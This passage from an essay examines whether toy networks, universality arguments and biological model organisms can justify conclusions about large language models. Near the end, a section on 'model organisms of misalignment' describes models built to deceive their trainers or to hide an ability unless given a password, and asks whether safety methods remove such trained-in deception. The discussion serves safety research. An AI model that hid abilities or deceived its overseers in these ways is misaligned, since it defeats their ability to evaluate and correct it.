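The threshold of 1/2 is less secure than the conclusion that sharing can do better than dropping a feature. Shi and colleagues note that a network that drops a feature does better if it outputs the feature's average instead of zero. This lowers its loss to p(1 − p), and sharing with zero biases then has the lower loss only below p = 1/3. If the sharing network also uses its best biases, with weights still at +1 and −1, the threshold rises to about 0.38.

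A calculation of this kind shows that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent finds them. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained networks, using feature values spread evenly between 0 and 1. With two features and one dimension, they varied the sparsity of both features and the importance of the second. Depending on these settings, the trained networks left out the second feature, used the whole dimension for it, or stored both features in the dimension, and the changes between these outcomes were abrupt. With five features and two dimensions, networks stored only the two most important features when all five were always present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, as two opposed pairs, and at 90% they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

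These experiments don't measure how common each arrangement is, even within the toy setting. For one set of small networks, which were hard to train, Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 copies at each level of sparsity and displayed the one with the lowest loss. They report that typical solutions were often similar. Still, while choosing the best of 1,000 is a sensible way to find out which arrangements are possible, it is a poor way to estimate how common they are.

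It can also be hard to tell what an existence proof has proved. Shi and colleagues review a dispute about a 50-neuron network trained to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse inputs. The network beat a baseline that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest, so the original researchers concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Later experiments found that the target output contained an unintended mixture of the inputs, and that removing this mixture eliminated the network's advantage. Another team then trained a network on the task without the mixture, using the fourth power of the error as the loss, and each neuron in that network did serve 10 to 12 inputs.

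### What the toy network leaves open about language models

A single small trained network with superposition is enough to show that a hidden layer can hold more usable features than it has dimensions. In the toy model, sparse features and a nonlinear operation to remove interference favour superposition. Language models also have nonlinear operations, and many of their features are probably sparse. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models know about some of the paper's own authors, who presumably come up in far fewer than one in a million tokens. They still wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expected superposition to carry over but were much less sure about the pentagons and other geometric arrangements of features.

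Their main evidence from real networks was that the toy model's predictions matched earlier observations of polysemantic neurons. In the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, such neurons are more common in later layers, where features are presumably rarer. But a network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. If two neurons represent two features along perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, both neurons respond to both features even though each feature has its own dimension. Shi and colleagues add that polysemantic neurons also form in networks with more capacity than they need, and that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

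More direct evidence comes from counting features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to express a model's hidden values as combinations of a few directions from a long list. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) credits the toy models with helping to prompt this line of work, and applies the method to Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. *Representational Capacity* (2026) treats the millions of features extracted from that model, far more than its dimensions, as direct evidence of superposition. The geometric part of this argument is certainly right, since a space can't contain more mutually perpendicular directions than it has dimensions.

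The weak point is the assumption that every extracted direction is a feature of the language model. According to Shi and colleagues, an autoencoder can split one feature into several directions, which inflates the count. Autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values also scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis, while noting that some extracted features influence behaviour. This description seems fairer. To confirm the hypothesis, researchers would have to find more features than dimensions in a single layer, show that these features aren't fragments or products of the method, and change them one at a time to see whether later layers use them as predicted. Some researchers already use superposition to explain other phenomena,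 such as scaling laws, and those explanations need separate evidence.

### Understanding, representation and learning

Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, argue that what we can understand with a toy model depends on whether it belongs to a well-confirmed theory. A model of the Sun and a single planet belongs to Newtonian mechanics, which provides a way to add the other planets and correct the orbit. An embedded model like this can give how-actually understanding, a grasp of how the phenomenon really arises, if the theory justifies the idealizations. Schelling's checkerboard model does not belong to such a theory. It shows that segregation could arise among people who move only when fewer than about 30% of their neighbours share their colour, but it doesn't show that Chicago became segregated in this way. Reutlinger and colleagues conclude that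 this and some other stand-alone models give how-possibly understanding, though they don't say that all stand-alone models are limited to this.

The superposition network is stand-alone rather than embedded in the sense that matters here, even though it and a language model both train by following gradients, and researchers know the training rules exactly. An astronomer can use Newton's laws to calculate what another planet would do to the orbit, but nobody can yet calculate what a language model's unknown features, with their unknown frequencies and correlations, would do to the arrangements in the toy network. The network therefore gives a how-possibly explanation of polysemantic neurons. Reutlinger and colleagues argue that such explanations are valuable partly because they help scientists build better models, and the work on sparse autoencoders is a good example of how they can direct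 research.

In *Talk about toy models*, Joshua Luczak's main example of a model that is useful without representing anything is the Kac ring, a circle of black and white balls that all move one place at each step and change colour when they pass certain marked points. The colours soon look mixed, but the rule is reversible and the starting arrangement always returns. Physicists can use the ring to show that these properties are compatible without treating it as a representation of a gas. The calculation with two features works the same way if its purpose is to show that one dimension can usefully carry two features. But when Elhage and colleagues use it to explain polysemantic neurons, it has to represent something, because x₁ and x₂ must then stand for features of real inputs, such as a floppy ear in a photograph. Luczak's view therefore suits counterexamples and existence proofs better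 than explanations.

Roberto Fumagalli is more sceptical. In *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models*, he criticizes philosophers who think we can learn about the world from models with no established resemblance to it. He argues that they haven't explained which properties of such models would make this learning possible, and that they overstate how much we can learn from them. This objection is serious for Schelling's checkerboard but less so for the superposition network, which is itself a neural network trained on data and so shows that some neural networks use superposition. Fumagalli's doubt still applies to what the toy network can show about language models. It gave researchers a reason to look for superposition in Claude 3 Sonnet, but showing that superposition is there depends on what they can establish about the features they extracted.

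## Does the physicist's argument for minimal models apply to neural networks?

Physicists can answer Fumagalli's objection for some models by showing that a crude model and a real material belong to the same universality class. Systems in such a class behave alike at large scales because their differences in detail do not affect that behaviour. If toy networks and language models belonged to the same universality class, researchers would not have to defend each simplification separately.

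### Why some magnets behave like boiling water

When water boils in a closed vessel, liquid and vapour exist side by side. As the temperature rises their densities approach each other, and at 647 K the difference disappears. Carbon dioxide does the same at 304 K. Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, describes what such fluids have in common. Just below the critical temperature Tc, the difference in density follows a power law:

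difference in density ∝ ((Tc − T)/Tc)^β

The exponent β is about 1/3, so moving eight times closer to the critical temperature roughly halves the density difference between liquid and gas. In 1945 E. A. Guggenheim plotted the liquid and gas densities of eight fluids against temperature, dividing each quantity by its value at the fluid's critical point, and all eight fell on one curve. Magnets whose atoms point only up or down lose their magnetization by the same law and with the same exponent. Estimates of β from 1971 were 0.35 for carbon dioxide and xenon and 0.315 for the three-dimensional Ising model, and later work brought both to about 0.33. The two-dimensional Ising model has a different exponent, 1/8.

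The renormalization group explains this agreement. In Leo Kadanoff's version, a physicist divides a lattice of 81 arrows into nine blocks of nine and replaces each block with a single arrow that points the way most of its arrows did. The physicist shrinks the new lattice to the old spacing, adjusts the strength of the interactions, and repeats the procedure. Each round discards some small-scale detail and produces a new system. At their critical temperatures, many different systems end up at the same fixed point, a system that the procedure leaves unchanged. Physicists can calculate β from what the procedure does near the fixed point, so every system that arrives there has the same β. These systems form a universality class. Strictly, only an infinite system can reach a fixed point, but a large real system near its critical temperature starts close to a path that leads to one, so it behaves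 much as an infinite one would.

This result also clarifies the old dispute over Ising's model. Adding interactions with slightly more distant neighbours, whose absence Heisenberg blamed, changes the critical temperature but not the exponent. The exponent does change if the number of dimensions changes, or if the two-valued arrows that van Vleck suspected are replaced with arrows that can point in any direction. Whether a detail can be ignored therefore depends on the behaviour being studied. The two-valued arrows are harmless for studying whether a solid can magnetize at all, but not for studying how its magnetization fades near the critical temperature.

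### Batterman and Rice's argument

Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, turned this reasoning into a general account of how very simple models explain. Their main example is a lattice gas, in which particles move across a hexagonal grid in one of six directions. When particles collide and their momenta cancel, each turns by 60 degrees. Averaged over thousands of particles, the motion looks remarkably like that of a real fluid, although no real fluid consists of particles on a hexagonal grid. The argument that the lattice gas is still explanatory has three premises:

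1. Shared behaviour: a class of systems with different small-scale details behaves in the same way at large scales.
2. Irrelevance: a mathematical procedure, such as the renormalization group, shows that those details do not affect the behaviour.
3. Membership: the model and its target both belong to the class.

In both the lattice gas and real fluids, particles affect only their neighbours, the total momentum stays constant, and no direction is special on a large scale. But Batterman and Rice deny that sharing these features is what makes the model explanatory. They say that an account of its explanatory power must also explain why these features are necessary for the behaviour, why the other details are irrelevant, and why such different fluids have these features in common. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns*, a later paper by Rice, adds that members of a class may have very different causes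 and mechanisms.

Lange (2015), in *On “Minimal Model Explanations”*, objects that the account makes explanation symmetrical. If belonging to the same class lets the lattice gas explain water, it should also let water explain the lattice gas, and physicists don't explain their models that way. McKenna (2021), in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, replies that Batterman and Rice want to explain the pattern across all the fluids, not the behaviour of water in particular, and that the demonstration that the differences don't matter explains this pattern. This answers the objection, but it means that the model itself contributes little to the explanation. McKenna accepts that without the demonstration, the match between lattice gas and fluid could be a coincidence. Physicists might then still use the lattice gas to predict flows, but they could not use it to explain them.

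Lange also argues that Batterman and Rice's account reduces to the kind they reject, because flowing to the same fixed point is itself a feature that the model and its target share. McKenna answers that we can't tell from this feature how accurate the model has to be. Batterman grants that a good minimal model shares the most important features of its target, but insists that we still have to show why those features are the important ones.

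In *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, Povich (2016) doubts both that the renormalization group can answer the three questions and that anyone needs to answer them. The method shows that some details are irrelevant, but not why. Similarly, we can know that the cerebellum seems to be irrelevant to consciousness, even though it has more neurons than the cerebral cortex, without knowing why. Explanations don't usually need to answer such further questions. We can accept that apples, tomatoes and bowling balls roll down a slope because they are roughly spherical without knowing why all three are spherical. Lange had similarly argued that an explanation isn't incomplete just because it raises a further question. Povich sees the renormalization group as a method for finding the features that matter. In this view, a model explains by representing those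 features correctly, which lets us work out what would happen if they were different.

Povich's account seems better to me than Batterman and Rice's only in how it treats explanation. The two accounts nearly agree on what scientists must do.

Both require someone to find out which details are irrelevant, and both require the target to have the features that matter. Many liquid crystals lack those features because their rod-shaped molecules favour one direction, so the lattice gas is a poor model of them.

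Batterman and Rice also apply their argument to Ronald Fisher's explanation of why many species have equal numbers of males and females. Povich points out that they don't say which mathematical method would replace the renormalization group there. Anyone who applies the argument to neural networks also has to specify a replacement.

### Untrained networks

Mathematicians have shown that the distribution of a wide neural network's outputs before training does not depend on some details of how its weights are drawn. For example, a network with n pairs of weights gives the output (a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ)/√n for input x = 1. Its weights could come from coin flips, as +1 or −1, or from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1. When n = 1, the coin-flip network can only output +1 or −1, whereas the Gaussian one can output any number. As n grows, both output distributions approach the same bell curve.

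A procedure like Kadanoff's shows why. It adds the terms in pairs, divides each sum by √2, and repeats. Each round keeps the variance at 1 but halves the excess kurtosis. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, and is zero for a Gaussian. It starts at −2 for the coin flips and at 6 for the Gaussian weights. After ten rounds, which combine 1,024 terms, it is about −0.002 and 0.006. The Gaussian distribution is the fixed point, and the procedure removes everything about the weights except their variance.

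*Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* (Hanin, 2021) proves that as a random network's hidden layers widen, its outputs for any set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution. The result holds for any fixed depth and essentially any activation function in practical use, when the weights are independent with mean zero and variance proportional to 1/width, and the biases are Gaussian. The proof works up through the layers. If one layer's values are held fixed, each unit in the next layer is a sum of many independent terms, so it is nearly Gaussian. Its variance depends on the layer below only through an average over that layer's units, which settles to a constant as the layer widens. The units therefore become independent of one another, and the same reasoning applies to the next layer.

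Hanin's theorem assumes that all higher moments of the weights (the averages of w³, w⁴ and so on) are finite, as well as the variance. Bassetti and De Palma (2026), in *Gaussian equivalence for CNN with non-Gaussian weights*, weakened this condition for convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image. With an activation function such as ReLU, a finite moment of any order above the second is enough for a finite set of inputs. To cover a whole region of inputs, their proof requires more finite moments than the input has entries, which means more than 3,072 for a 32-by-32-pixel colour image.

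*Random ReLU Neural Networks as Non-Gaussian Processes* (2024) proves that the limit is not Gaussian for certain heavy-tailed weights with infinite variance, so networks with such weights fall outside the class. In these networks, a few enormous weights can dominate the sum, however many terms it has.

Networks in the class share only the Gaussian shape. Suppose a network with one hidden layer uses a squaring activation function and receives the input x = 1. Its output variance is 1 if the first-layer weights come from coin flips and 3 if they are Gaussian. Depth and the choice of activation function also change the covariance between outputs for different inputs. These variances and covariances are like critical temperatures, which differ between fluids in the same class.

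A wide network whose weights are set by coin flips is therefore a true minimal model of Gaussian outputs, but the theorem describes untrained networks. It extends to trained networks in the lazy regime, but those don't learn features. Describing real networks also requires the finite-width corrections that Roberts discusses, which Yaida (2019) first worked out systematically in *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths*.

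### Trained networks of different widths and designs

Width is the detail that theorists have come closest to proving irrelevant in networks that learn features. Simon and colleagues describe the maximal update parameterization, which scales the initial weights and learning rate so that features still change at infinite width. In Transformers trained on Wikipedia text, the best learning rate stayed nearly constant across widths with this scaling, but fell as width increased with the standard one. Engineers can therefore tune a narrow network and reuse its settings in a wide one. The theory describes the infinite limit and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at practical widths. The theory also compares networks that share an architecture and data, whereas a toy model usually changes at least one of these.

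Diffusion models provide evidence about architecture. They generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. If the steps involve no further randomness, each noise sample leads to exactly one image, so researchers can give two models the same noise and compare the results. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023) compares seven models this way, all trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The models differed in architecture, training method and sampling procedure, yet even the least similar pair scored 0.70 and 0.68 on two similarity scales with a maximum of 1.

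Those seven models were all trained on the same photographs. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a stricter test, which used two sets of 30,000 faces with no picture in common. Researchers trained a convolutional network and a Transformer on each set. Given the same noise, all four models produced similar faces, and images from models with different training sets resembled each other more than they resembled the closest training pictures. A model that fitted its training set perfectly would only reproduce pictures from that set, so models that fitted the two sets perfectly would have produced different faces. The networks must therefore depart from a perfect fit in similar ways.

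The same work found that the statistics of the training data do matter. A linear model that uses only the mean and covariance of the pixels accounts for much of the agreement, and two random samples of faces have nearly the same mean and covariance. When the researchers used training sets whose statistics differed, the models agreed much less. Povich wants an explanation to include this kind of information about what happens when a feature changes. The linear model is also a plausible minimal model of the agreement, though it leaves out higher-order statistics that deep networks use. The experiments lack an argument that covers architectures nobody has tried, which the renormalization group provides for fluids.

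### Do representations converge?

A network's representation of an input is the list of values that the input produces in one of the network's layers. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks' representations converge as the networks become more capable, even when one network processes pictures and another processes text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Researchers test it by comparing relations between inputs. For instance, they check whether two captions that are close together in a language model match pictures that are close together in a vision model.

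Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why larger networks can look more alike than they are. Some similarity measures, including linear CKA, give a positive score even to unrelated representations, and this score grows with the width of the representation relative to the number of inputs. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance.

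To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions and recalculated the best match. They used a high value among the shuffled scores as the new zero. If the real score is 0.5 and this threshold is 0.4, the corrected score is (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17. They applied the method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pictures with text. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. Another measure counts how many of an input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks, and its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. They regard this as refining the hypothesis rather than refuting it.

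*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that linear CKA differs from neighbour counting in two ways: it considers all the inputs together, and it depends on numerical similarities. The paper therefore introduces a measure that is global but does not compare distances. For each network, it joins all the inputs using the links with the smallest total length, then counts how many links two networks share. After the same correction, this agreement also rose with capability. Requiring the lengths of the shared links to match more closely weakened the agreement and flattened the trend. However, some of these requirements are extremely strict. At the middle setting, a 1% mismatch in length reduces a link's contribution to 0.37, and a 10% mismatch reduces it to less than 0.0001, so low scores at that setting are weak evidence that the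 distances are unrelated.

In physics, theory predicts that systems in the same class share β but not the critical temperature. Researchers who study representations have no such theory, so they must look for the shared quantity by trying different measures. Until they settle on one, the exact meaning of the shared-behaviour premise remains unclear.

### Which premises hold for trained networks

The table includes untrained networks for comparison, since they are the only case where all three premises have proofs.

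| Behaviour | Shared behaviour | Irrelevance | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian outputs before training | Proved at infinite width | Proved for the shape of the weight distribution, given enough finite moments | Proved for networks that meet the conditions |
| Same best learning rate at different widths | Measured | Partly explained by theory at infinite width, measured at practical widths | Measured for narrow and wide versions of one design |
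| Similar images from the same noise | Measured | Measured for a few architectures and training methods | Measured in part for a linear model, assumed for other toy models |
| Similar neighbours in representations | Measured, but dependent on the measure | Assumed beyond the networks tested | Assumed for toy networks |

The hardest premise to defend for a typical toy network is that it belongs to the same class as large networks, because membership depends on why the networks in the class behave alike. Simon and colleagues compare universality in deep learning both to renormalization and to convergent evolution, in which species that face similar problems arrive at similar solutions. If small details matter less as networks grow, a toy network trained on artificial data might still behave like a large one. But if networks become alike because they all fit natural data, artificial data may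 put the toy network outside the class. The diffusion experiments support the second possibility, since agreement fell when the statistics of the data differed. Simon and colleagues also cite evidence that similar representations may come from structure that natural datasets share, such as the power laws found in both images and text.

Elhage and colleagues trained their superposition network on artificial data of this kind, and the way it arranged features depended on how sparse the features were. The statistics of the features are therefore relevant details, and a universality argument can't justify a toy model that gets them wrong.

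## Are toy networks like the model organisms of biology?

Biologists generalize from one species to another without anything like the renormalization group. A geneticist who finds a gene in fruit flies can look for its counterpart in mice without first proving that differences such as wings are irrelevant. Flies and mice inherited much of their cellular machinery from a common ancestor, so the geneticist has reason to expect similarities that nobody has checked yet. If toy networks had a substitute for common ancestry, researchers could use them to learn about large networks without a universality argument.

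### How the fruit fly became a standard

Thomas Hunt Morgan's group at Columbia University took up the fruit fly in the early twentieth century, as Levy and Currie recount in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models* (2015). Flies lived on the windowsill, needed little room and bred fast enough for the group to follow heredity through many generations. Within a few years the group reared most of its flies in the laboratory and bred standard strains, which made experiments easier to compare. Some advantages emerged only later, such as the giant chromosomes in the fly's salivary glands. Morgan's group applied its findings to moths, cats, rabbits and several plants, though it never said exactly how far the findings extended.

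The term "model organism" was still uncommon in the late 1980s and spread with the genome sequencing projects of the 1990s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), the US National Institutes of Health published an official list of model organisms in 2000, and the list had grown to 13 species by 2007. The label also affected funding, since projects on these organisms won grants at a higher rate than applications in general.

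Ankeny and Leonelli (2011), in *What's so special about model organisms?*, argue that most laboratory species aren't model organisms. They distinguish an organism's representational target, the phenomena it stands for, from its representational scope, the range of species it stands for. When Marcello Malpighi studied frogs' lungs in the seventeenth century, the target was respiration and the scope was mammals. They reserve the term "model organism" for species with a broad scope and a very broad target. Biologists use these species to study genetics, development, physiology and more in one intact animal or plant.

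That breadth depends on shared infrastructure. Stock centres send out standard strains, databases such as FlyBase and WormBase collect results, and researchers are expected to contribute to both. A biologist who sees something odd in a standard strain can compare it with decades of earlier work on nearly identical animals.

Few toy networks come close to this. Researchers use Elhage and colleagues' superposition network to study how features share dimensions, and it would be little help with how language models recall facts. It is more like the squid whose giant nerve fibre let physiologists measure electrical signals that were hard to reach in other animals. Philosophers call such species Krogh organisms, after the physiologist August Krogh, who advised choosing whichever animal makes a given problem easiest to study. Pythia, a family of small language models, is closer to the fruit fly.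 Anyone can download it in several sizes, with copies saved at many stages of training and versions that started from different random weights. (The MNIST digits play a similar role among datasets.)

Choosing organisms for convenience can also bias the results. Ankeny and Leonelli note that the fruit fly and the roundworm *C. elegans* are both highly specialized, and that their genes often differ greatly in sequence from the mammalian genes they are meant to represent. Levy and Currie cite critics who say that easily reared species tend to lack complex life cycles. Researchers who choose networks because they are easy to understand run the same risk, since these networks may lack whatever makes large networks hard to understand.

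### Specimens and analogues

Levy and Currie argue that biologists learn from flies in a different way than they learn from theoretical models. Their example of a theoretical model is Vito Volterra's account of fish in the Adriatic. Fishing almost stopped during the First World War, and afterwards predators made up a larger share of the fish. With V for the number of prey and P for the number of predators, Volterra's equations are:

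dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP

Prey multiply at rate r, and predators die at rate m. The constant a measures how readily predators catch prey, and b is the number of new predators per prey eaten. Both populations rise and fall in cycles, with averages of m/(ab) prey and r/a predators. Fishing that removes both at rate f lowers r to r − f and raises m to m + f. If r and m are both 1 and f is 0.2, fishing increases the average number of prey by 20% and reduces the average number of predators by 20%. When fishing stops, the predators recover and the prey decline, as happened in the Adriatic.

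Volterra's equations falsely assume that fish meet at random and that prey would multiply without limit if there were no predators. He applied them to the Adriatic because they kept the feature he thought mattered: predators limit the growth of prey, while prey support the growth of predators. Levy and Currie call this reasoning by analogy. The modeller knows which features the model shares with the target and judges whether they are enough.

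Biologists, by contrast, treat a fly as a representative member of a larger class and extrapolate from it to other members. Levy and Currie describe two kinds of support for this. The first is circumstantial evidence. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how nerve signals travel in the squid, and they suggested that other animals' nerves work the same way because sodium and potassium had similar effects in frogs, crustaceans and others. The second is common ancestry. Nobody has measured the metabolism of a living colossal squid, so biologists estimated it from smaller squid in the same family.

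The distinction concerns how scientists justify an inference, so a living thing can also serve as a theoretical model. In the 1970s Michael Wade bred flour beetles under different regimes to compare selection among groups with selection among individuals. The beetles stood in for any population under the same kinds of selection, and he did not think his results applied especially to beetles.

Sartori (2023), in *Model Organisms as Scientific Representations*, replies that organisms represent their targets just as other models do. On his account, an organism exemplifies certain properties, meaning that it has them and researchers use it to draw attention to them. A key then translates these properties into claims about the target, as a map's scale turns centimetres into kilometres. Scaling a drug dose by body weight is a simple key. Other keys match parts by function. For example, the main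 protein marking the boundaries between folded regions of the genome in vertebrates appears at only 28% of such boundaries in flies, where other proteins probably matter more. Researchers who use flies to study how the human genome folds have to match proteins that do the same job, so the fly is not simply a sample of the human case.

Sartori also denies that indirect support is unique to organisms. Nothing in Volterra's equations shows that they describe real fish closely enough, so they too depend on background knowledge for support. He concludes that organisms and other models differ only in degree.

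Sartori is right that researchers should state the key, and this is especially useful for networks. A Transformer's attention is divided among parallel units called heads, and a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so "layer 3, head 1" in one network need not correspond to the head with the same label in another. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) lists five ways in which components of different networks could correspond, each of which would be a different key. The components could do the same job, appear at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy similar regions of the space of possible weights.

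But a key only specifies the researcher's claim about the target. Sartori accepts that evidence for the claim has to come from elsewhere, so an important part of Levy and Currie's distinction still holds. Volterra had to name the features his equations shared with the sea, whereas common ancestry supports expectations about features that nobody has compared.

### What could replace ancestry?

Some networks have a common ancestor. Two chatbots fine-tuned from the same base model, for example, both began as copies of its weights. Separately trained networks share at most a recipe: an architecture, an optimizer (the rule for updating weights), a kind of data and a training objective. Organisms inherit copies of their parents' genes, but each of these networks starts from new random weights, so its mechanisms have to form again during training.

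So it is an empirical question whether the same recipe produces the same mechanisms. Trott tested this with Pythia models of 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using nine random seeds for each size. The seed sets the initial weights, among other things. At 16 points in training, he measured how much attention each head paid to the previous token. In all four sizes, heads specializing in the previous token appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion of the 300 billion tokens. A single curve relating the strongest head's attention to the previous token to the training step accounted for 95% of the variation across all the networks. The larger models developed these heads somewhat earlier and more strongly. The heads' positions were less consistent, especially between sizes.

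This is good evidence that a shared recipe can partly substitute for shared ancestry, but Trott chose an easy case, because looking at the previous token is simple and obviously useful for predicting the next one. The networks also shared their training data, and the largest was tiny by current standards. Trott acknowledges that attention patterns alone don't establish what a head does. Biologists expect more basic mechanisms to generalize further, and this rule of thumb may carry over to neural networks. Ankeny and Leonelli (2020), in *Model Organisms*, add that evolutionary conservation still needs empirical support in each case.

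A shared training recipe also has an advantage over shared ancestry, because researchers can vary the recipe. Although biologists can't rerun evolution with one condition changed, researchers can retrain a small network with different data or a different optimizer and see which mechanisms still form.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related dispute about using networks to study human and animal minds. Hardalupas argues that such networks are Krogh organisms rather than model organisms, because there is no principled basis for generalizing from them to a definite class of living things. This objection is weaker when the model and its target are both networks, especially if they are built and trained in similar ways.

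| Toy setting | What it shares with a large language model | What differs | What an inference rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Transformer trained on ordinary text | Architecture, type of optimizer, objective, kind of data | Size and amount of training | Extrapolation from a specimen |
| Transformer trained on invented biographies | Architecture and objective | The data | Extrapolation for what the architecture can do, analogy for what depends on the data |
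| Superposition network | Gradient-based training, a nonlinear operation, probably sparse features | Architecture, objective and data | Analogy |
| Two-matrix linear network | Gradient descent and layers that multiply together | Almost everything else | Analogy |

The superposition network is a trained neural network, so it is easily mistaken for a specimen, but Elhage and colleagues used it much as Wade used his beetles. They apply it to language models on the basis of a few stated similarities, which give no reason to expect others, such as features arranged in a pentagon. A small Transformer trained on text does give some reason to expect further similarities, but only a weak one when the target model is thousands of times larger.

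### The extrapolator's circle

Even a good specimen may differ from its target in ways that matter. A researcher seems to need detailed knowledge of the target to rule this out, but anyone with that knowledge would not need the specimen. The philosopher Daniel Steel named this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), which Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*.

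Steel's main example is aflatoxin, which causes cancer in rats but did not in experiments on mice. People exposed to it had more cancer, but that correlation could have had another cause, and no ethical experiment could settle the matter. Toxicologists therefore needed to know whether humans are more like rats or mice.

Steel's answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the chain of steps from cause to effect in the animal. They then compare it with the target only at steps where an important difference is likely, preferably late ones, because differences at earlier steps would show up there. Mice, rats and humans metabolize aflatoxin similarly in the first phase, but in the second phase mice detoxify it very effectively, whereas rats and humans don't. The toxic product binds to DNA in the livers of living rats and causes a characteristic mutation, which also appears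 in human cells grown in a dish. Toxicologists could therefore conclude that rats were the better model without tracing the whole process in a living person.

*Models and mechanisms*, which proposes comparative process tracing, requires any account of animal extrapolation to explain how extrapolation can succeed despite relevant differences between model and target, and how researchers can judge a model when they know little about the target. The method meets both requirements in the aflatoxin case, but it depends on knowing where differences are likely to arise.

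That knowledge can be wrong. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* describes the trial of TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells through a receptor called CD28. The part of the receptor outside the cell has the same sequence in humans and the monkeys used for testing. Six volunteers received one five-hundredth of the dose that had been harmless in monkeys and suffered a catastrophic immune reaction. One proposed explanation is that the reaction came from a type of cell that carries CD28 in humans but not in monkeys, a difference nobody had checked for.

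Researchers who have a network's weights are in a much better position than the toxicologists, because they can disable any component of the target without harming a patient. This makes the toy model less important in one respect, since Levy and Currie point out that when biologists check the target directly, they no longer use the organism as a stand-in for it, only as a guide to what to look for. But such a guide is valuable when the target has billions of weights, because testing for a known mechanism is usually far easier than discovering an unknown one. For example, induction heads work with previous-token heads to help a network continue a repeated sequence, by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting whatever followed it. A researcher who has learned this from a small network can look for both kinds of head in a large one, disable them and see whether the network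 still continues the sequence.

Access to the weights only partly removes this circularity. The target can have the toy network's mechanism and others that the toy network lacks, as in the antibody trial. Weights also don't show how training produced them, and repeating the training of a very large network with one change is usually too expensive. The companies that build the strongest models also often keep the weights private. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as unanswered which findings are specific to one model and whether current methods will work on future ones.

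The forum post *Structural proxies* points out that people who want to make superhuman AI safe have no such system to study yet. They can't compare even one step of a toy model's mechanism with the target's, so the circle is as hard for them to escape as it ever was in biology.

### How AI safety changed the term

AI safety researchers responded to this lack of access partly by building examples of the failures they feared. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), a forum post from researchers at Anthropic, called for "in vitro demonstrations" of such failures, including AI systems that deceive the people training them. In the least realistic demonstrations it describes, researchers steer a model into bad behaviour, which proves only that the behaviour is possible. The most realistic ones, where the behaviour arises despite developers' efforts to avoid it, provide evidence about how likely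 it is.

This changed the meaning of the term. Morgan found his flies in the wild and studied them because he thought their heredity was typical. A misaligned model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw, or have trained differently to see whether a flaw appears. The closest counterpart in biology is a disease model, such as a strain of mice bred to develop tumours. Pythia fits the older sense of the term better.

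Francis Rhys Ward, in *Three types of model organism*, sorts the AI versions by purpose:

- Worst-case model organisms test safety techniques on a problem that researchers have made as hard as possible. An example is a model that hides an ability unless the user supplies a password.
- Natural model organisms show how a failure could emerge from realistic training, for example when fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave more widely.
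- Constructed model organisms have the feared property because researchers trained it into them directly, by a method that no developer would use in practice.

Each type supports a different inference. A technique that works on a worst-case model should also work on a real one, but only if the artificial problem is harder. One commenter on Ward's post objected to merely hoping that it is, and someone replied that researchers need good reason to believe it. Natural model organisms are the closest to specimens, since they share most of their recipe with ordinary models. Another commenter proposed adding an equivalent of knockout animals, in which biologists disable a gene to find out what it does. The AI equivalent would be a model trained with one stage left out. Someone replied that such models count as natural model organisms, because they too help researchers understand ordinary training.

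Constructed model organisms have the same weakness as many disease models. A mouse can develop a tumour that looks like a human one but has a different cause and responds to different drugs. Similarly, a safety technique might remove deception that researchers trained into a model but fail to remove deception that arose from ordinary training. The 2023 post suggested that if standard training removed the flaw from every such model, this would be evidence that the flaw is unlikely to arise in practice. That evidence would be weak unless the researchers had inserted the flaw in several very different ways. Ward similarly recommends building model organisms by independent methods, because behaviour that appears in all of them is less likely to come from any one method.

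## How good are XOR, MNIST and CIFAR-10 as standard test systems?

AI researchers compared their test systems to fruit flies long before deep learning. In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod defended spending expensive computer time on chess by calling it the drosophila (fruit fly) of artificial intelligence. In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, Ensmenger (2011) argues that the choice of chess shaped AI research in ways nobody had planned, much as the choice of flies favoured the study of heredity over that of embryos.

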